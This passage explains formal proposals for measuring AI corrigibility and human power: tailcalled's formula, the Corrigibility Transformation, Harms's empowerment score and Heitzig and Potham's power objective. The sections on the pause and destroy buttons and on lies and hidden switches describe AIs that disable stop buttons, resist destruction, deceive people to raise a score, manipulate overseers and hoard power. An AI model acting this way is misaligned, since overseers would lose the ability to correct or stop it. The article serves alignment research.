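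The number of cases to cover grows just as fast. If people can press a stop button once, in any of twenty minutes, there are 21 possible histories, including the one in which nobody presses it. With twenty yes-or-no instructions, there are 2²⁰ possible histories, more than a million. The number of subagents in *A shutdown problem proposal* grows the same way, because its general form needs a separate one for every possible sequence of instructions.

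### Mixing conditions with interventions

tailcalled's later repair keeps the interventions but applies them to situations that arise in the ordinary way. Let S be the condition that people really do come to want to press the button, and F the condition that they don't. For either condition C, define

Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C],

and let the AI maximise

U = Control(S) + Control(F).

An intervention forces a wish on people, whereas a condition selects the runs in which they have it anyway. In two of the full formula's four terms, E[B_s | S] and E[V_f | F], the intervention sets the wish to what it already was, so people behave just as they would in deployment. The other two, E[V_f | S] and E[B_s | F], change the wish in an otherwise realistic situation. An AI trained this way would see people react to it during training, so it would have less reason to treat their reactions as a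 sign that training had ended.

The conditions also restore a link between people's wishes and the AI's behaviour, which brings back Soares's test. tailcalled imagined an AI that openly seizes the stop button and starts mass-producing paperclips. Under S, people would quickly want to stop it. If they try, the AI shuts down. If they inexplicably don't, an intervention must be holding them back, so the AI carries on pursuing V. Only the F terms count against this plan. tailcalled could think of few situations in which nobody would mind such an AI, and those were extreme, such as a black hole swallowing the Earth, which would score badly on V. tailcalled thought that an AI that behaved well for this reason would not be reasoning sanely, and that the formula needed a more principled fix.

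The repair therefore addresses only part of the conceded problem. It puts realistic reactions into the training data, but S and F still describe a single yes-or-no wish. tailcalled gave no version for the meal planner, and the obvious one, which adds a condition for every dish and every change of mind, would bring back the exponential growth.

*Corrigibility Transformation* avoids the mismatch by using a counterfactual about the AI's own choice rather than people's wishes: the reward the AI would get if it refused changes to its goal. The AI really can refuse without penalty, but accepting earns a small bonus δ. In the paper's main example, an agent crosses a grid towards a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. A button off the direct path disables such requests. The detour to the button would only waste time, since the agent can already refuse without penalty, so it goes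 straight to the target. It accepts any request it receives because accepting earns δ.

The reward doesn't depend on the AI falsely believing that people ignore what it does. Prompting language models with a version of the method also sharply reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. But the method covers only updates that arrive through designated channels. It doesn't give the AI a reason to keep people informed enough to send the right updates, so that reason has to come from the original goal.

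## Harms: how much the overseer's actions matter to the overseer's values

Tailcalled's formula covers a single yes-or-no wish. In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a score that covers everything an overseer might want. It measures how much better the world turns out, by the overseer's own values, because the overseer acts on those values. Harms withdrew the formula in 2025 after finding that an AI maximising it could have a reason to make the world as bad as possible.

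### One goal instead of four criteria

The formula grew out of a view about which goal to give an AI. Harms thinks the 2015 criteria all follow from a single property, and that building them one at a time is a mistake because each depends on the others. For example, an agent that people can reliably switch off must also keep them informed, maintain the controls and accept repairs to its own mind.

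Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the AI's only goal. The AI would aim to empower its overseers (they say "principals") to guide, correct and control it, and would do useful work only because the overseers ask for it. In one of their examples, an overseer tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure of corrigibility because the agent is pursuing something other than its overseer's power to correct it.

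Harms first tried to measure corrigibility with a points system. The AI gets 50 points if the overseer exists and can give commands that reflect their preferences, and another 100 if it follows those commands. It loses 200 if it manipulates the overseer, which includes disabling or killing them. If the overseer has already asked for paperclips, the AI has to make paperclips to earn the 100 points, but it never gains by killing anyone to make more, because the penalty exceeds the 150 points available.

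Harms did not trust these numbers. Nearly every action has some tiny chance of changing what a person values, so a strict rule against manipulation would apply the full penalty almost every time. Harms therefore looked for a graded measure, starting with a definition of power.

### The causal diagram

The definition uses a causal diagram with four variables:

- X, the environment, which covers everything that comes before the overseer's values and action, including the AI's policy
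- V, the overseer's values, a function that gives every possible outcome a number
- A, the overseer's action, such as an order
- D, the domain, which is the part of the world that the values are about, such as tonight's dinner.

The environment affects the other three variables. Values affect the action, and the action affects the domain. Values can also affect the domain directly, if somebody reads the overseer's mind and acts on what they find.

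Harms scales all value functions to fit within the same bounded range, such as −100 to 100, so that a person whose values happen to use larger numbers doesn't count for more. Harms does not stretch each function to fill that range, because some people hardly care what they eat, and control over dinner gives them little power over anything that matters to them.

### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms illustrates power with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her dinner. Her power is about 31 if they carry out her orders 70% of the time, and about 56 if they always do. If they read her mind and ignore her orders, her power is exactly 0, however much she enjoys the food.

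The following numbers are invented, but they give the same results. Alice has three choices for dinner. She values pizza at 80, hot dogs at 12 and broccoli at −20, and she always orders her favourite. The calculation compares her order with a random one based on somebody else's values, where all six ways of assigning the three numbers to the dinners are equally likely. The random order is equally likely to be pizza, hot dogs or broccoli, so its average value to Alice is (80 + 12 − 20) ÷ 3 = 24.

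With perfect servants, Alice gets 80 if her order comes from her own values and 24 on average if it comes from random ones. The difference, 56, is her power. Servants who are 70% reliable bring each of the other two dishes 15% of the time, so ordering pizza brings her

0.7 × 80 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.15 × (−20) = 54.8.

A random order still brings 24, because the servants' errors favour no particular dish. Her power is therefore 54.8 − 24 = 30.8.

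Strictly speaking, this is what Harms calls local power, which applies to one particular set of values. For an environment x and values v it is

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)],

where

- d ~ P(D | x, v′, a), with a ~ P(A | x, v)
- d′ ~ P(D | x, v′, a′), with a′ ~ P(A | x, v′)
- v′ ~ Q.

The sign ~ means "drawn from". Q, the value prior, is a fixed distribution over the values an overseer might have had. The first half of the formula is the average value of the outcome, according to v, when the overseer's action comes from v. The second half is the average, still according to v, when the action comes from v′ instead.

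### Why there is a second draw of values

The second set of values, v′, lets us check whether the world would still go well if the overseer's action were a mistake. An order based on somebody else's values is usually a mistake by Alice's values. If she would have had a good dinner even after such an order, her actual order was not the reason for it. If pizza is the only food in the kingdom, she gets 80 every night whatever she orders, so her power is 80 − 80 = 0.

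The formula also gives Alice v′ in both halves, which is why the mind-reading servants score zero. If it gave her v in the first half and v′ in the second, they would bring her favourite dish in the first half, worth 80, and a random dish in the second, worth 24. They would then score 80 − 24 = 56, the same as for perfect obedience. Under the actual definition of Harms, they read v′ both times and bring the same random dish, so they score 24 − 24 = 0.

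Harms wants this result because a machine that acts on what it believes people want may disregard what they tell it. If it is confident that shutting down would not serve their real wishes, it will keep going when they tell it to stop.

Local power can also be negative. Contrary servants, who always bring one of the two dishes Alice did not order, give her (12 − 20) ÷ 2 = −4 when she orders pizza. Her power is then −4 − 24 = −28, so she would do better to order at random.

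Channel capacity ranks these servants differently from Harms's measure. The capacity between Alice's orders and her dinners is about 1.58 bits for perfect servants, 0.58 for contrary ones and 0.40 for those who are 70% reliable. A contrary servant rules out one dish for certain, which is more information than an unreliable servant provides. Harms's measure places the unreliable servants above the contrary ones because it uses the orders Alice would actually give and the value she places on the result. If she knew the servants were contrary, her power would rise, because she could order broccoli, the dish she likes least, and get pizza or hot dogs, worth 46 on average.

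This also answers two of tailcalled's objections to Turner's score, the unknown password and the torture chamber. Harms's definition of power depends on what people would do, not everything they could do. Whatever they wanted, people would not guess the password or enter the chamber, so neither gives them any power under this definition.

### Why the prior is fixed in advance

Local power depends on what the overseer happens to value. To get the overseer's power in an environment, Harms averages it over the same distribution Q:

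power(x) = E[local power(x, v)], with v ~ Q.

In Alice's case, the six sets of values differ only in how the dishes are swapped, so they all have the same local power, and her power with perfect servants is also about 56.

Using P, the probabilities of the values that the overseer really has, would let an AI raise the score by influencing those values.

In an invented case with perfect servants and two dishes, pizza lovers value pizza at 50 and salad at −50, and salad lovers do the reverse. The overseer is a pizza lover with probability p, and the formula uses this probability for both draws. The first half of the formula is always 50, because everybody gets what they order. In the second half, the value is 50 if the two draws agree, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², and −50 if they disagree. The power is then 200 × p × (1 − p), which is 18 for somebody who is 90% likely to prefer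 pizza and 50 for somebody equally likely to prefer either dish. An AI optimizing for a high score would have a reason to make people's tastes more random.

If p were 1, the power would be 0, because the formula would treat the overseer's order as inevitable, with no alternative to compare it with. If acting on one's values usually backfires, so that power is negative, an AI could raise the score to zero by making people's values completely predictable.

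Any distribution Q that is fixed in advance removes both incentives, because nothing the AI does to people can change it. Harms proposes one that gives simpler values a higher probability, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Equal weights work in the Alice's dinner example, but most settings have infinitely many possible value functions, and no distribution can give them all the same positive probability. A reader later suggested using a learned distribution of the short-term goals a person might have.

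The weighting towards simplicity can favour values that are not human ones. A desire for as many paperclips as possible is much easier to specify than what most people want from life. If two AIs respond well to different kinds of overseer, the one that responds better to people with simple aims can get the higher score, even if no such people exist.

Q also excludes the AI's knowledge of its overseer from the calculation. Even if the AI knows exactly what the overseer wants, it scores nothing for providing it unless it would have provided something else for an overseer who had acted differently. Harms's proposal therefore differs from the idea that an AI will defer to people as long as it is uncertain about their values. Such an AI may stop deferring once it has learned enough.

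Harms calculates power separately for each environment before averaging over environments, to avoid a misleading inference. An AI could pick a random number and use it to decide both what to do with the world and what to make its overseer want. If the environment were not held fixed, one could infer the number from the overseer's values, and the world would always seem to suit those values. Holding the environment fixed also fixes the number, so the world stays the same whichever values the calculation assigns to the overseer.

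### From power to a score for the AI

Power describes the overseer's situation, whoever is responsible for it. To find the AI's contribution, Harms compares the AI's policy π with the null policy π₀:

empowerment(π) = E[power(x) | π] − E[power(x) | π₀].

Empowerment is the overseer's expected power when the AI follows its policy, minus the overseer's expected power when the AI does nothing. This is not the information-theoretic empowerment that Turner adapted.

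Suppose Alice depends on the 70% reliable servants unless an AI takes over the kitchen. An AI that always cooks what she orders raises her power from 31 to 56, so its empowerment is about 25. An AI that reads her mind and ignores her orders has an empowerment of about −31, even though it serves her favourite dish more often than the servants would.

Empowerment alone gives an AI no reason to leave people's values as they are. If the AI could give its overseer more power by brainwashing them, it would do so. Harms therefore multiplies empowerment by a second factor:

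corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Here sim is the similarity between the probability distribution of the overseer's values given the AI's policy and their distribution if the AI had done nothing. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. This factor uses P rather than Q because it is meant to protect the overseer's actual values.

One possible similarity measure is exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the overseer would have preferred pizza with probability 0.9 if the AI had done nothing, and the AI's influence reduces this to 0.5. The divergence is

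0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51,

which makes the similarity 0.6. An AI with an empowerment of 25 would then score only 15.

Harms multiplies the two factors because there is no obvious exchange rate between them. Adding them would require deciding how much change in a person's values is worth 15 units of empowerment. With a product, a high score requires both factors to be high.

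Multiplying empowerment by the similarity factor penalises manipulation only when empowerment is positive. An AI with an empowerment of −31 that leaves its overseer's values alone scores −31. If it changes those values so that the similarity falls to 0.6, its score rises to about −19. An AI that maximised the score would choose neither policy, since it could get zero by doing nothing. But someone comparing two harmful AIs by score could rank the more manipulative one higher. Harms also considered the similarity factor a crude measure of manipulation, because it penalises welcome changes of mind too.

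### The shutdown problem in three steps

Harms tested the score on a version of the shutdown problem from the 2015 paper. The AI acts first and may disable its shutdown button. The overseer then acts, for example by pressing the button, and the AI responds, for example by shutting down.

The AI's policy consists of an early action and a table that gives its late action in every situation it might then face. Harms lets this table depend on the overseer's values as well as the overseer's action, as if the AI could read the overseer's mind. This should make little difference, because only responses to the overseer's action can add to the overseer's power.

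In a small example with invented numbers, an overseer who wants a shutdown values it at 50 and continued operation at −50. An overseer who wants the AI to continue has the opposite values. Q assigns each overseer equal probability. If the AI does nothing, the overseer has no power over the outcome. None of the policies changes the overseer's values, so corrigibility equals power.

| Early action | Late action | Score |
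|---|---|---|
| Keeps the button working | Obeys | 50 |
| Keeps the button working | Does the opposite | −50 |
| Disables the button | Carries on | 0 |
| Frightens the overseer into pressing the button, whatever they want | Obeys | 0 |
| Shuts down at once | None | 0 |

The last row shows why the AI waits to hear from its overseer. Suppose it is 99% sure that the overseer wants a shutdown. If it shuts down at once, the expected value to the overseer is 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50 = 49. If it waits and obeys, the overseer gets 50. An AI that cared only about satisfying the overseer would therefore shut down early if waiting lost as little as 2 points.

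Under Harms's score, the AI still waits. Shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to an overseer who wanted something else, and Q gives that possibility a weight of one half, however unlikely it really is. Waiting lowers both halves of the formula by the same 2 points, so that loss makes no difference. Once the overseer presses the button, the AI shuts down, because a late action that follows the overseer's choice gives the overseer power.

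Until then, the AI has a reason to leave the overseer's values alone, help the overseer express them, and prepare to carry out whatever the overseer asks. If the overseer's actions had no connection with their values, the overseer's power would be zero whatever the AI did. An AI can therefore raise the score by giving people a better way to state what they want.

Potham and Harms give an informal example of this. An agent that doesn't speak English has an overseer who does, and it considers learning the language. Learning would use resources the overseer might need, but it would let the overseer correct the agent in words. The agent decides to study only when this won't distract either of them, and once it knows the basics, it tells the overseer what it is doing and offers to try to forget the language if learning it was a mistake.

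Harms acknowledged that the solution to the shutdown problem is incomplete. In the original version, the AI does useful work, such as making paperclips, until somebody tells it to stop. In the three-step version, it only prepares for an order. For the AI to do work before it is stopped, the overseer needs at least two turns, one to assign the task and another to stop it. Harms extended the formula to several points in time but found that the extension behaved badly, partly because the overseer's values can change from one point to the next.

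### Could the AI dictate the order?

One reader suspected a loophole in which the AI leaves the overseer's values alone and manipulates only what the overseer orders, since some wishes are easier to satisfy than others. For example, if pizza is the easiest dish to make, the AI could get Alice to order pizza every night.

Harms replied that this would reduce Alice's power to zero. If she orders pizza no matter what she wants, the action is the same in both halves of the formula. The two halves therefore have the same average, 24 with the numbers used above, and cancel out. The AI serves exactly what Alice ordered, but her order no longer depends on her values.

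Partial pressure has a smaller effect. If the AI dictates Alice's order half the time and otherwise leaves her alone, her power is half of 56, or 28. Harms suspected, but did not prove, that any pressure on the overseer's action reduces their power if it doesn't come from their values.

The reader eventually accepted that the formula worked with a single order, then asked about an AI that is ordered to shut down while carrying out a task. Such an AI might try to prevent the shutdown order so that it could finish the task. The flaw that led to the withdrawal came to light while Harms was working through a toy problem for this reader.

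### What the formula left out

Harms described the formula from the start as certainly wrong, and named several gaps.

Harms's measure has no safeguard against errors in the AI's causal model, which the AI uses to calculate the overseer's power. If the model wrongly shows that a button works, the AI will count an overseer who can press it as powerful and see no need to repair it. Harms guessed that a robust policy would change little if the AI's beliefs became less certain, but had not worked out the details.

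The formula also has no term for warning people about problems they have not foreseen. A warning can raise the score only indirectly, by helping the overseer choose actions that better fit their values. Potham and Harms expect more from a corrigible system. In their example, an overseer tells an AI to maximise a company's profits. The AI asks about the time frame and limits on its methods, offers to point out harm to others, and promises that the overseer can change or stop the task at any time.

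The third gap concerns an overseer who has died. The AI has a reason to keep its overseer alive, but a dead person takes no actions, so their power is zero whatever the AI does next. If the AI believes that its overseer is dead and cannot be revived, the formula gives it no basis for choosing between shutting down, looking for a new overseer and continuing with its last instructions.

Harms also thought it would be a grave mistake to centre a highly capable AI's training on such a formula. Calculating it exactly would take far too much computation in any realistic setting, so developers would have to approximate it. Harms argued that they would then do better to train the AI to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, because people are better at spotting a subtle failure in a concrete case than at writing an equation that rules it out.

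Even so, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, which appeared in June 2025, before the withdrawal, suggests a training method that uses a formal score. An AI would learn by trial and error with simulated overseers, using a mathematical measure of corrigibility as its reward, and developers would then train language models on its successful runs. The paper cites Harms's 2024 work for the measure. It also suggests training on written examples of corrigible behaviour, the method Harms had preferred.

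## Turner and Heitzig: what people can achieve across many possible goals

Harms's score depends on what the overseer does. In 2020, before publishing the policy-modification score, Turner had suggested a more basic quantity to measure directly, the range of goals people can achieve. Turner's reasoning was that people want to be able to correct an AI because correction keeps many goals within their reach. Turner offered this as a way of understanding corrigibility, and Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, Harms's co-author, later turned a similar idea into an objective for an AI.

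### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

In Turner's example, a small game, an overseer decides whether to turn on an AI. If the AI stays off, the overseer chooses between two endings, donuts and dogs. If the AI is on, it chooses the ending, and it can also choose pancakes, which the overseer can't reach alone.

A goal P is a payoff function, which gives every ending a number. Turner writes pol(P) for the policy that the overseer would follow if P were their goal. This policy reflects the overseer's real abilities, so it may be far from the best one. The attainable utility of P in a state s is the payoff the overseer can expect from following it:

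V_P(s) = E[P(ending) | start at s, the human follows pol(P), the AI follows its own policy].

An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set S of goals if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S.

In other words, turning the AI on leaves the overseer no worse off, whichever goal in S they have. Turner would measure losses over a limited period, such as a year, and ignore very small ones.

With invented payoffs, the attainable utilities in the game are as follows.

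| Payoffs by the overseer's goal | AI off | On: pancakes | On: donuts | On: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes 10, donuts 4, dogs 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Donuts 10, pancakes 4, dogs 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Dogs 10, pancakes 4, donuts 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Any ending the AI picks obstructs at least one of the three overseers. If the AI doesn't know the overseer's goal, only the overseer can fit the choice to it. If the AI added pancakes to the menu and handed the choice back, each of the three overseers would get 10 and none would lose anything.

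The comparison gives a separate number for each goal. For an AI that picks pancakes, the changes are +6, −6 and −6. Turner draws such profiles as a graph, with goals along the horizontal axis and separate lines for "on" and "off". An AI that maximises paperclips produces a tall spike at paperclips and almost nothing elsewhere. An average can hide this unevenness. If pancake lovers valued pancakes at 40, the average change would be +8, although the other two overseers would still lose 6 each.

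Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive depends on which goals are in S. Every AI obstructs anyone who wants no AI ever to be turned on, so Turner leaves out goals of that kind. An AI that prevents torture and helps with everything else is non-obstructive as long as S doesn't include torture. The profile also depends on the overseer's abilities. Superintelligent overseers might lose very little by turning on a paperclip maximiser, because it could not stop them from pursuing their goals.

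### Correction as a hedge

If people knew exactly what they wanted and could build it into an AI, the AI would only need to serve that goal. Since they can't do this, Turner thinks they should want an AI that would do no harm under any of the many goals they might turn out to have. Such an AI would be weakly aligned with all of these goals, most of which are counterfactual. Correction helps because overseers know more about their own goals than the AI does, so their corrections are likely to reflect those goals.

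Correction is therefore only a means, and Turner gives cases where an AI is corrigible but obstructs people, or the reverse. A corrigible AI might accept every correction but still obstruct people by acting so fast that the corrections come too late. Another AI might hide where nobody can reach or correct it, yet leave everyone as well off as before, because it replaces the little energy it uses and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI.

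One reader thought corrigibility offers more than non-obstruction, because people can keep correcting a slow AI until it actively helps them. Turner agreed that something like this may hold, under conditions nobody had yet spelled out. Carey and Everitt later proved how non-obstruction relates to obedience and vigilance.

Turner's definition also covers harmful manipulation without defining it. If an AI talks people into something that serves their goals badly, their attainable utility falls, and the comparison shows the loss. The definition does not count manipulation against the AI if it leaves people no worse off.

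### Cases that look wrong

Turner acknowledged several awkward results. If a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills them first leaves nobody worse off and so counts as non-obstructive. If turning on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a freak chain of events, the friendly AI counts as highly obstructive. Turner explained that the definition concerns what happens, not what the AI is trying to do.

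A third case is an AI that nobody can correct but that makes people much better at achieving almost any goal. Turner thought it would be odd to call such an AI "incorrigible", even though it literally is. In practice, Turner would still want an AI that people can modify, because they could hardly be sure in advance that it would empower them.

The comparison with "off" can also be hard to define. A reader pointed out that people whose AI failed to start might turn on a similar one, which they would then have to compare with another. Turner suggested imagining what people could achieve by their own efforts in a limited time, such as a month. This also excludes most cases in which the world is already doomed.

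Another reader objected that non-obstruction can forbid good advice. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is excellent for Q but poor for P. An AI finds a plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. Telling them about it would lower the attainable utility of Q by 1%, so non-obstruction requires the AI to keep quiet. The reader and Turner agreed that allowing a small loss, such as 2%, would solve the problem in the likely cases. Turner added that he never meant non-obstruction as a rule for an AI to follow.

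### How Heitzig and Potham compute capability

An AI that bases its actions on what people can achieve needs a way to weigh one goal against another. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a single number for the AI to maximise. In 2026 they derived a revised version from a list of axioms.

In Heitzig's framework, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the room is clean. The AI has a model of how the world works and a model of how people behave. The behavioural model has the same role as Turner's pol. It gives the probability of each action a person might take, given the person, the state and the goal. It can include habits, social norms and mistakes. In one version, people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise choose with some noise, so better actions are more likely but not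 certain.

The AI uses this model to estimate how well a person would do if they had a given goal, without holding any beliefs about which goal they actually have. Heitzig and Potham leave out such beliefs because people's goals change, their behaviour fits more than one goal, and any prediction of their goals is uncertain. They want to find out whether an AI can be useful as well as safe without them. They also describe a compromise in which the AI learns what people probably want and gives those goals more weight.

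A person's capability for goal g in state s is

- C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended without g
- C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)] otherwise, where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they reach it, discounted for delay. With γ = 0.9, if they have an 80% chance of reaching the goal in two steps, their capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65.

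### Adding up goals, people and time

A person's individual power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The parameter ζ is greater than 1 and usually 2. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. In Turner's game, the overseer has 1 bit while the AI is off, 0 bits if the AI imposes pancakes, and 1.58 bits if it hands back the choice with pancakes added.

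Raising capabilities to the power ζ favours reliability. With ζ = 2, somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Somebody who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has a capability of ½ for each result. The squared capabilities sum to 4 × ¼ = 1, so this person has 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham proved that their axioms determine this formula except for the value of ζ and the choice of unit. One axiom requires power to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. Another requires a person's total power across two unrelated parts of life to be the sum of their power in each, which leads to the logarithm. The axioms also require power to stay the same when goals are relabeled or when a goal that nobody can reach is added.

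The next step combines the power of everyone affected:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where the sum runs over people h. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, or one free choice between two options. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away the first person's choice, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so no gain for the second person can make up for the loss. The protection is limited, however. With three people at 1 bit each, the AI can raise P by taking away one person's choice if the other two each get more than four options in return.

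The AI then looks at the future:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ],

where the sum runs over the present time t and all later times u. The factor γ_r gives less weight to the distant future. A large η makes the AI avoid periods in which people have very little power, even if they have plenty at other times, and a large ρ makes it avoid gambling with their power.

Finally, the AI chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

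2^(β Q(a)), where Q(a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))].

The AI is more likely to take better actions, but for any finite β it sometimes takes worse ones. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because their formula almost certainly leaves out something important about power, and an AI that maximised the score might destroy whatever is missing.

Unlike non-obstruction, this score allows trade-offs between goals. If an AI removed dogs from the menu and added pancakes and waffles, the overseer's power would rise from 1 to 1.58 bits, although anyone who wanted dogs would be worse off.

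### Why channel capacity is not enough

Several researchers have used information-theoretic empowerment, the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states, as an objective for helpful AI. Empowerment is simpler than Heitzig and Potham's formula because it needs no list of goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig show what this measure leaves out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026).

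In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three turns. The AI can either let the person reach any of the goals or give them a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone wants. The person can flip one switch or do nothing on each turn, so the board gives them eight options per turn and a channel capacity of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the AI lets them reach the goals instead, the capacity is about 3.7 bits, because there are only 13 possible histories: the person reaches one of four goals on one of three turns, or reaches none. An AI that maximises channel capacity therefore offers the switches, although the person's capability for every goal is then 0 instead of 1.

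In another example, an interface gives people what they ask for 90% of the time. If somebody swaps its two labels, people never get what they want, but the outcomes still carry the same 0.9 bits of information about what they wanted. Individual power differs between the two interfaces.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each environment, they ranked the states by channel capacity, by how much the outcome reveals about the person's goal, and by a lower bound on that information computed from individual power. The rankings often differed, although every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were swapped. The first two measures agreed on the best state in 58% of environments, and the last two in 42%. The choice of measure can therefore change which situation an AI steers people towards, even in randomly generated environments. The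 researchers do not claim that maximising any of the three would be safe.

They also propose a way to monitor systems that people already use. It needs a list of goals and two figures from interaction logs: how often people achieve their goal, and how many of the listed goals a typical session satisfies. If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical session satisfies a quarter of the listed goals, the outcomes reveal at least 0.96 of a possible 2 bits about what people wanted. This bound needs careful interpretation, because a system that always avoided what people wanted would also score above zero.

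### A key and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small simulated grid. A person wants to reach a green square, but a locked door blocks the way and only the AI can use the key. The AI has no information about the green square and treats every open square as a possible goal.

In the first stage of training, the program learned how the person would move towards each possible goal. In the second, the AI learned a policy that increased the person's power. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way to let the person through. Opening the door raised the AI's score only because it let the person reach more squares.

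The experiment shows that an AI can give useful help without guessing what a person wants. It is weak evidence about corrigibility because the grid has only one person and no stop button, and the AI has no way to deceive anyone. To study what the grid leaves out, Heitzig and Potham rely on calculations in small hand-built games.

### Instructions and confirmation

In one of these games, a person wants the AI to do either task A or task B. The AI can choose a task, offer two unlabelled buttons, or label the buttons and commit to obeying them. If the AI chooses, the person can get only one of the two results, so they have 0 bits of power. With unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, so their capability is ½ for each task and their power is log₂(½) = −1 bit. With labelled buttons, a person who never presses the wrong one has 1 bit. The AI therefore labels the buttons and obeys them, without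 forming a view about which task the person prefers.

People make mistakes, so the AI may also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly. In the 2025 paper, the AI asked twice because the calculation left out the delay in the first round. Heitzig and Potham included that delay in 2026.

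The AI also limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. For a person whose accuracy has the value β_h, the best number is about

k = (e^β_h − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives 19 options, from which the person would pick the one they meant only 53% of the time. With five options they would be right 83% of the time, yet the formula gives them less power, 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. Although the score rewards reliability, it can still be higher for a menu that people would find frustrating.

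### The pause button

Heitzig and Potham predict that the AI will usually let people pause it but will try to stop them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end the help it provides, while a pause would only interrupt that help.

Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one more goal, that of pausing the AI, so the numbers become 101 while it runs and 91 while it is paused. With a typical choice of parameters, the AI tries to minimise the average of 1/X, where X is the number of goals within reach. If the person is likely to want a pause 5% of the time, the average is

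0.95/101 + 0.05/91 ≈ 0.00996.

Without the button, the average is 1/100 = 0.01, which is slightly worse, so the AI keeps the button working. If the person has a 20% chance of wanting a pause, the average with the button rises to 0.0101, which is worse than 0.01, so the AI disables it. The AI disables the button whenever that chance is above about one in eleven.

The limit falls as people come to rely on the AI. If they could reach only 50 goals without its help, the AI would disable the button once the chance of a pause exceeded about 1%. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume it may break down at any time, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much.

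The destroy button is safe only if people hardly ever want to press it. In the example with 90 and 100 goals, the AI keeps this button working only if the chance of a press is below about one in 1,200 per step, assuming pauses are rare and the AI discounts each later step by 1%.

This clearly fails the 2015 criteria because the AI decides whether people may stop it, using its own estimate of what they would lose by stopping it.

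### Lies, hidden switches and dangerous options

The score can also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of reaching their goal. If both defect, each has a one-in-six chance. If only one defects, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a one-in-three chance.

Each of two people does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If both predict correctly, one defects and the other cooperates. An AI can raise the score by convincing each of them that the other will defect, so that both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lie raises their combined power from −3.3 bits to −1.8. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether the lie would be wrong. They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI expects them to do.

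The AI may also gain power as a side effect. In another game, it opens a series of boxes full of switches, most of which have labels that only the AI can read. It hands over the switches that people can use but keeps the rest, because handing those over would only delay opening the next box. People gain power with each box, but the AI gains more. The formula doesn't count the AI's own power, so the growing gap doesn't lower the score.

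Concern for people's future power can also make the AI paternalistic. Suppose it could give somebody a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can reach 100 goals, a far-sighted AI gives them the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below one in a million per step.

### What changes when correction drops out

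Directly measuring what people can achieve catches some failures that a test of correction would miss. If an AI shuts down on request but its drones kill everyone, as in tailcalled's scenario, attainable utility and individual power both collapse. This approach also avoids having to decide which changes to an AI count as corrections, or whether a persuasive argument counts as manipulation.

The main loss is protection against mistakes in the calculation itself. Turner doubted that anyone could work out what people would do under every possible goal, but didn't think this mattered for a purely conceptual tool. Heitzig and Potham's AI has to act on a model of this behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate one. A working pause button would help people recover from such an error, but an AI that overestimates how much people need its help has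 a reason to disable the button.

The list of goals is another source of error. Heitzig and Potham note that a goal counts for more if somebody divides it into many variants. They consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But this version would also give weight to where each speck of dust lies in a room, when people only care whether the room is clean.

Overseers also lose their special position, because the score covers everyone the AI affects and an overseer's wish to shut it down is only one goal among many. The AI may refuse to shut down if other people depend on it.

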